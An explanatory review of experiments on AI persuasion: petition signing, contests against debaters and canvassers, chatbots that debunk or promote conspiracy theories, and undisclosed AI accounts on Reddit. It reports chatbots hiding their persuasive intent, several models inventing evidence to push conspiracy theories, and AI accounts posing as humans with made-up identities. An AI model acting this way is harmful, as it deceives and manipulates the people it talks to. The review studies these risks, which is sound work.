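The petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026 measured actions as well as attitudes. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

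In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 participants, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The second experiment used some newer models, but it also used new tactics and some different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that the models had become more persuasive.

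The effects on money were smaller. Participants in the first experiment received a bonus of between 50 pence and 4 pounds, and could give some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave 8 pence more on average. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation led to 2.3 extra clicks, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was.

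The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight tactics in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But with so few versions to compare, the true correlation in the first experiment could still be moderate, as high as about 0.5.

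The results for particular tactics make the separation between changing attitudes and getting signatures more convincing. Chatbots that gave facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes in the second experiment, but they were the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the tactics did best, at 23.7 points. The differences between tactics were fairly small, and even the least effective one had a large effect.

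Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who has always disliked factory farming does not need more facts about it, but may need a reason to sign a petition today. Canvassers in New Haven similarly prompted people to act when they raised turnout.

Claim density therefore explains changes of opinion better than it explains action. A campaign that wants signatures has less reason to make many claims and risk false ones. But getting someone to agree to small commitments until refusing would feel inconsistent is arguably closer to exploiting a weakness than to giving reasons. The researchers had also told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

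Signing a petition takes a few minutes and leads to some unwanted email. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results may not apply to more demanding decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

### Paid participants

All of these experiments paid their participants, so they cannot show how many people would have such conversations without payment. The petition experiments, for example, paid about 12 pounds an hour.

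Hackenburg and colleagues note that participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two turns for the same fee, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already set time aside for a survey, and television or family chat didn't compete with the chatbot quite as it would for a voter at home. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the typical participant wrote only 68 words in the whole conversation, about 10 per turn, and participants spent most of the time reading.

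People who sign up for online surveys may also be more willing than others to listen to a machine. The British researchers adjusted their results to match the population's age, sex and education, and the results barely changed, but this adjustment can't correct for differences in curiosity or trust. Comparisons between tactics are probably more reliable than the measured size of each effect. If facts work better than stories on paid participants, they may well work better on other people too, even if both effects are smaller.

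The experiments also presented only one side's arguments. A participant who had just heard 20 arguments for a policy rated it before anyone could argue against it. Opponents in an election would also find such arguments hard to answer, because they are made in private. Hackenburg and colleagues could check the chatbots' claims because they had recorded every conversation, but they have not published the transcripts, to protect participants' privacy.

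## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A chatbot that moves opinion by 9 points might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Researchers can test this by giving people and machines the same task, and they have run such contests since 2019, starting with debates.

### Debates before an audience

In 2019 IBM entered a program called Project Debater in a public debate against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. The program argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience agreed with its side and 13 per cent with Natarajan's. Afterwards, 62 per cent agreed with the program's side and 30 per cent with Natarajan's. But 58 per cent thought the program had done more to enrich their knowledge, while 20 per cent thought Natarajan had.

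One debate is weak evidence, and a side that starts with 79 per cent support has more to lose than to gain. Still, the more informative speaker lost support. Both sides had equal speaking time, so the program could not win by producing more words.

Language models did better a few years later. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a system in which several models share the work of a debate. It faced ten human debaters, and the versions built on the strongest models matched or outranked them. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans because software transcribed their arguments from speech. People seldom cite references aloud, which lowered the humans' scores for sources.

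In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged it without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. It usually beat the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only equalled them on convincingness, evidence and originality. The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether the model or a person had argued for it.

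In a debate, each side can answer the other. A canvasser or a campaign chatbot usually talks to the listener with no opponent present, and a good debater might be poor at persuading people in that setting.

### How the experts were chosen, paid and prepared

The most direct test of one-to-one persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Software randomly assigned each listener on arrival to type with an AI, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human.

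The first three experiments covered ten British policies, including keeping the monarchy, raising the pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Every position included a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers". A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

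The weakest human group was a representative sample of online survey workers. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions and 11 former continental champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, so they could pick positions they expected to argue best.

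For the third experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the survey workers, the best performer won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. The tournament players and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

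The effects below are shifts on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the control group. They come from a model that combines the first three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top tournament players | £24 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
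| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The canvassers did no better than the tournament players, which is surprising given the canvassers' experience of 10,000 conversations. But that experience was in talking rather than typing, and the canvassers had less time to prepare than the debaters.

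### Why the lead over the debaters has two values

Hackenburg and colleagues give AI's lead over the elite debaters as 4.6 points in one place and 6.0 in another. The 4.6-point figure comes from the combined model, which estimates a single effect for AI across three experiments. That effect is 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters.

The second figure comes from a model that estimates AI's effect separately in each experiment. It compares the debaters only with the AI systems tested in the same experiment, and those systems did better than the overall average. AI's effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so the third must have lowered the combined figure.

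The 6.0 is the fairer score for that contest, because random assignment decided whether each listener got a debater or an AI. The 4.6 draws on more conversations with AI, so it is the safer guess about how another set of models would do. By the same reasoning, AI's 5.9-point lead over the canvassers may be too large, because the canvassers competed in the experiment where AI apparently did worst.

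AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In the first two experiments, people were more likely to drop out if they had a human partner, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left, and AI still led.

An average could also hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. None exceeded AI's effect, and the best, a debater, reached 9.9 points. These estimates are cautious by design, because the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, and a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. When the researchers removed that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates looked significantly better than AI's (43 debaters had two estimates each), fewer than the roughly 16 expected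 by chance.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested whether persuaders could improve by studying the AI that beat them, as people have in Go. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the listener, and ask what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

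After coaching, the debaters wrote about 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. They became only about 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. Coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, the most of any human group, but AI moved it by 4.1 points more.

The researchers then handicapped the AI. Before coaching, a debater's typical message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's had 294 words and arrived almost at once. In a new condition, the researchers aimed to hold the AI to an average of 51 words a message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying.

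The delay was easy to impose, but models are bad at writing to a set length. The researchers therefore reset the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

Here E is the average length they were aiming for, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations that are finished. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6, or about 44 words. If the model averages that length over the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

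The AI tied with the coached debaters when its replies were slowed and shortened in this way. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the same models were 4.2 points more persuasive.

The experiment does not show whether the length or the delay mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. A listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. But the listeners' ratings suggest that the main loss was information. Their scores for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their scores for enjoyment and feeling understood. Listeners also found the slower AI more human.

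The humans were also at a disadvantage. To stop anyone pasting in text from a chatbot, the software blocked copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The debaters therefore wrote at about 34 words a minute, whereas a campaign worker who texts voters could send a prepared paragraph in a second. Nobody has tested debaters with 200 such paragraphs ready, and they might close much of the gap with the chatbots.

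### True claims and false ones

The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of humans and versions of AI. The number of claims had also predicted persuasion in the 2025 study of British issues.

The effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and the thirtieth claim adds much less than the third. Going from 12 claims to 37, a little over one and a half doublings, added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

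As far as these conversations show, false claims worked about as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89 per cent for the number of all claims. If listeners had discounted the false claims, the accurate ones alone should have predicted persuasion better. The gap is weak evidence on its own because there were only a handful of groups to compare, but it fits the finding that listeners' suspicions of lying were almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate.

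This weakness probably has little to do with machines, since a listener who can't spot an AI's false statistic is unlikely to spot a canvasser's. But judging from the reported increase, the debaters made only about three claims per conversation before coaching. At the same error rate, someone who talks to the AI would hear about 12 times as many false claims as someone who talks to an uncoached debater.

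Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a chatbot could leave voters better or worse informed depending on what it replaces.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much listeners donated to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, competed with 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had collected for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, facts of this kind had worked better than facts about the issue. After about ten minutes of conversation, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

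Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The widely repeated "nearly 3x" comes from the first version of the paper, from June 2026, which reported 17.2 and 6.4 points. The canvassers' effect in that version was only just distinguishable from zero, so the true ratio could easily be much higher or lower than three. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is better established than the ratio.

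Listeners also rated Claude above the canvassers on seven fundraising techniques, only one of which it had been told to use. The widest gaps were in helping people plan how they would act and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Listeners also found Claude more empathetic. People who have just enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it generously, so these scores don't prove that Claude used all seven techniques well.

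Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the paper substantially overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. The firm's record supports this criticism. It raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, about £36 each, whereas the listeners in the experiment gave away part of a bonus they had received minutes earlier. The experiment shows that Claude is better at getting very small donations through text chat, but not who would be better at getting people to sign up for direct debits on their doorsteps.

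### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. Listeners in the first two experiments had typically had their conversation ten months earlier, and the others about five months earlier. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Listeners from the fourth experiment received another £1 and the same choice, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

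The AI therefore kept about 15 per cent of its effect, and the humans about 5 per cent. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The researchers registered the experiments in advance but not the follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who ignore it.

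Timing would matter to a campaign. Fourteen minutes with a chatbot in the last week before an election could move a voter by several points on polling day, while the same conversation in January would have little effect by November. Many people talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but this is unknown because the experiments tested only one conversation per issue.

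### Typed conversations between paid strangers

As in the earlier chatbot experiments, the listeners were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. Repeated participation does not explain AI's lead, which held in listeners' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups. The issues were British, and seven of the ten were the kind that newspapers cover every week. Judging such issues is different from choosing between two parties that a voter has known for decades.

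The lead was also largest among people who started out against the position. It was 8.7 points for a fairly hostile listener and 3.7 for a fairly friendly one, partly because someone who already agrees has little room to move. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if the AI's advantage comes from telling people things they haven't heard.

Text gives an advantage to a machine that can write 294 words in a second. Saying the same reply aloud would take about two minutes, and the human would talk several times faster than they type. Among these studies, only *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested speech, in a small test where 24 people held spoken conversations with an AI. These conversations changed their views more than control conversations did, but the participants could also read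 a transcript as they went, and no human persuader took part.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added only a little to the persuasive power of text, so being limited to text may have weakened the canvassers less than one would expect. Trust is a bigger gap in the evidence, because every persuader was a stranger, and people often change their minds because of a friend or a doctor. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters.

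### More material or better judgement

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg (2026), in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, a talk at Cambridge, used "superhuman persuasion" for his own results. The phrase suggests a machine that understands its listener well enough to know exactly what to say, but the throughput test points to a more ordinary advantage, which is that the AI writes more words and writes them faster. Without these, it is about as persuasive as a well-coached champion.

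AI may even be worse than the debaters at choosing what to say. After coaching, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about 12, yet they tied. The debaters persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they picked the one that mattered to the listener, or because they persuaded in ways that a count of facts doesn't capture. When the researchers compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, humans led by 1.4 points with the slowed AI included, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the slowed AI, AI led by 0.9 points, which was well within chance.

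*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) directly tests how well a persuader understands the listener. In its game, the player tries to persuade the listener by choosing which facts to disclose. If the listener wants jobs and doesn't know that one proposal creates them, the player should mention the jobs and leave out the pollution. OpenAI's model o1-preview did far better than people when players were told what the listener knew and wanted, but worse when they had to find this out by asking.

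*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, 2026) used a similar game with a later OpenAI model, o3. With human targets, including some whose real beliefs were at stake, o3 outperformed human persuaders. The advantage was statistically significant only when the game revealed the target's state of mind. Moore concludes that a model can persuade people well through rhetoric, without working out their state of mind. Both models are now old, and a newer one might ask targets what they think.

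The AI's lead is still real. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic because it is fast and accurate, even though it lacks mathematical insight. AI likewise meets the definition of a narrow superhuman system at the task in these experiments, which was shifting a stranger's stated opinion in a short typed conversation. It beat every kind of expert the researchers recruited. The researchers limit their conclusion to text-based conversation and the experts they tested.

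Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, holding the attention of crowds and inventing ideologies. By that definition, he places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty. He gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable up to a point, but a lack of visible effects could also mean that few people have tried to use AI this way, or that nobody was measuring.

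Chatbots' lead shrinks outside paid studies, as estimates of campaign costs show. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs 48 to 75 dollars per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with 100 dollars for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but getting someone's attention costs the same however persuasive the chatbot is.

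If the advantage comes from volume, limiting models to human speed and length should reduce it. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls this a concrete measure that AI companies and regulators could adopt. But a limit of 51 words and a wait of a minute and a half would ruin a chatbot for most of its honest uses, so a company would have to apply them only to political persuasion, which it would need some way of recognising. A campaign running a downloaded model on its own computers could ignore the limits.

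## Chatbots and conspiracy beliefs

The debaters and canvassers argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so we can't learn from those contests whether chatbots are better at spreading truth than falsehood. Conspiracy theories, which attribute events to secret plots, are a better test because most popular ones are false. Researchers have used chatbots to argue people both out of these theories and into them.

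### The debunking experiments

Many psychologists thought that evidence could hardly change conspiracy beliefs because the beliefs met emotional needs, such as a desire for control. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested another possibility, that believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons for believing.

American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped anyone who gave a rating below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to a conversation in which the model either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Each conversation had three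 rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after debunking than after a neutral conversation. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. These falls are about 20 per cent of people's initial belief, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, still thinking the theory more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of people who talked to the debunking chatbot ended below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compared conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and said that the needs behind the beliefs remain.

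However, the effect had not faded significantly when participants in the first experiment answered again 10 days and two months after the conversation. In the British political study, by contrast, less than half of the shift remained after one month. One untested explanation is that voters keep hearing arguments from both sides, while in any given month few people hear a new argument that the moon landing was faked.

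*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in September 2026. In the corrected version, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20 per cent. The more detailed figures here come from the original article and may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

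The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from people who had used DebunkBot, a public version of the chatbot. About 61 per cent became less certain of their theory and 17 per cent more certain. These users had chosen to visit the site, most were Democrats, and there was no control group, so the figures are weak evidence about believers in general.

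### What a debunking conversation contains

The chatbot starts with hidden instructions to persuade the user, in simple language, to stop believing the theory. The instructions include the theory and how confident the user is in it. The user's written reasons are the first message, so the chatbot can address them in its opening reply.

Suppose a man believes that the hijacked planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovene edition of an article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand for *MIT Technology Review*, describes how the chatbot responds. It agrees that the fuel can't melt steel, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, according to which the fuel burns hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half and make the towers collapse. If the man gives another reason,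 the chatbot will answer that too.

Dollman's own conversation was about whether Covid had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The chatbot told him it was natural to question the coincidence of an outbreak so close to the laboratory, and later that he had raised important points about trust in large organisations. He found the tone patronising and the answers somewhat evasive. It replied best when he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. He concluded that the chatbot was probably too willing to debate on the believer's terms.

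The laboratory theory also shows a weakness in the instructions. They tell the model to argue against whatever the user describes, but nobody has conclusively disproved a leak. A few participants in the 2024 study named a theory that was certainly true, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly reduce their belief, but these participants made up only 1.2 per cent of cases, too few for a precise estimate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

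### Whether the facts or the manner persuade people

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking also worked when people perceived the AI as human. This suggests that a belief in machines' neutrality was not the only reason people accepted the chatbot's arguments. A separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), similarly concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the chatbots succeeded despite being perceived as AI.

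*Just the facts* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the debunking conversation. Most versions still reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers have since cited the study as evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) reports an older experiment, without AI, on 813 Hungarians. Rational arguments reduced belief, but asking participants to empathise with the people whom the theories accuse did not. Ridiculing believers also worked, so facts are not the only thing that can change these beliefs.

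New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could weaken these beliefs while the theories were still emerging and facts were scarce. It also asked people to examine their own reasoning and told them when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, which may partly explain the effect.

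### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

In the debunking studies, the chatbot was arguing for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot needs that advantage to persuade people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Someone who starts near 50 has as much room to move up as down, so this is a fairer comparison than one between committed believers and committed sceptics. An AI system with web access fact-checked the theories and classified 91 per cent of them as false.

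The chatbots were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested newer models from four companies with their usual safeguards.

| Chatbot | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking |
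|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 27% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | 6% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

In the first two experiments, the average changes in belief after promotion and debunking were statistically indistinguishable in size. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for the theory, and the participant ended the conversation 99 per cent confident and calling for collective action. Few people moved that far. In the first experiment, 7 per cent moved at least 40 points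 towards the theory after promotion, while 16 per cent moved at least 40 points away from it after debunking. Truth may therefore have an advantage in producing large changes of mind.

The participants did not notice that the promoting chatbot was less honest. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than the debunker's, and considered it no more biased. This was probably partly because it agreed with a suspicion they already had. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

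### What the safeguards changed

OpenAI's standard safeguards did almost nothing to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories, but a simple instruction to be truthful cut the effect by roughly two-thirds. With that instruction, the model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. The instruction weakened only the promotion of conspiracy theories and left debunking about as effective as before, whereas in the British political study, instructions to persuade with facts had made chatbots less accurate.

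The remaining effect probably came from true statements used misleadingly, which the researchers call paltering. Fact-checking each claim separately would not catch this. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that the US government once ran secret experiments on its own citizens, and let the listener conclude that it must now be spraying them from aircraft.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theories in only 21 per cent of conversations, although its instructions allowed it to lie. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to persuade that the theory was true. The other three companies' models promoted the theories readily. Gemini made the highest share of false claims but raised belief the least of the three, which fits the earlier finding that lies add little persuasive force. This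 is weak evidence, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Correction and sharing

After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99 per cent confident about the chemicals ended at 10 per cent. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also had a chatbot correct any false claims made by the debunking chatbots, and debunking still reduced belief.

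This was close to the best possible case for correction. Everyone received the correction immediately, along with an admission that the first chatbot might have misled them. Someone misled at home may get no correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone for ethical reasons, the experiments can't show whether beliefs induced by a chatbot would last two months, as the effects of debunking did.

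Debunking had a clearer advantage over promoting conspiracy theories when participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe.

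People who profit from attention may be less careful. DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa* describes what NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, found about a chatbot called Uncensored AI. Three American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of the chatbot's answers to support conspiracy theories, including the baseless claim that Israeli intelligence was probably behind Kirk's killing.

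### Pamphlets, videos and fact sheets

Unlike a pamphlet, a video or such a screenshot, a chatbot can answer the reader's own objection, and it can make up the answer if its instructions allow it.

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* reviews earlier research. About half of the interventions it covers were brief exercises meant to put people in a certain frame of mind, such as thinking analytically. Most of these reduced belief, but generally only a little. A later analysis of data from 28,000 people, described by PsyPost, suggests that corrections work better when they examine details such as dates and numbers and offer another explanation of the event. A debunking chatbot can do both for whatever theory the user describes. A well-informed relative could too, but few people know technical details such as the strength of hot steel.

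Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their two experiments. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of conversation, because many earlier studies tested people who did not necessarily believe the theory and so had less belief to lose.

Conversation may also make false information more effective. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний* (in Russian) describes an experiment in which 180 people read a news article and later answered questions about its contents. People who had discussed the article with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories, while those who had read a misleading AI summary did not clearly differ from people who had received no false information. Each group had only 36 people, so the size of the difference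 is uncertain.

### If truth has an advantage, and if it does not

If chatbots are equally good at promoting true and false beliefs, what people end up believing depends on who runs the chatbots and how many people talk to each one. With standard GPT-4o, about one conversation promoting a conspiracy theory would cancel one debunking it. With the instruction to be truthful, about 2.4 promoting conversations (11.0/4.6) would cancel one debunking conversation. These estimates assume that the effects add up and last equally long, which nobody has tested. But a propagandist would leave out the instruction, so the company that supplies the model would have to provide the protection.

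If truth has an advantage, wider use of chatbots could make people's beliefs more accurate even if some chatbots lie, as long as people who hear the lies also hear the corrections. The results on large changes of mind and on sharing give this some support. But the largest advantage for truth in these experiments came from the instruction to be truthful and from GPT-5.2's refusals, which both depend on whoever builds or instructs the chatbot. The participants' own ability to recognise false claims protected them much less.

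A chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories can't help people who never talk to it, however persuasive it is. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to use one. A chatbot that confirms their suspicions might attract them more easily, since participants found the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories more collaborative than the one that told them they were wrong.

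## Persuasion that hides its purpose

In most of the chatbot experiments, people knew that somebody was arguing with them. But a machine can pose as a human, hide the view it is promoting, or run dozens of accounts to look like many people. Researchers have tested the first two tactics on real people, but the third is still mostly a prediction.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to take part in these discussions. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described the experiment in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

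Their software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used a language model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then published the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

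The comments, written by language models, often included invented personal details. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, which the forum's moderators released after the experiment. In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a religion or a history of trauma. One account falsely claimed to work in tech and to have "met construction workers who can break down complex social issues" better than most political analysts.

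Nearly two-thirds of the AI comments appealed to personal experience, and three-quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or reports. Almost all disagreed with the poster about something, but most also conceded a point. According to earlier studies of the same forum, most human comments make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, and they could not tell which tactics worked. Their percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the comments.

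### The success rate

The Zurich researchers reported that 18 per cent of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17 per cent of the generic replies, 9 per cent of those from the model trained on the forum's comments, and 3 per cent of human replies. They claimed that the personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of users and that this was close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

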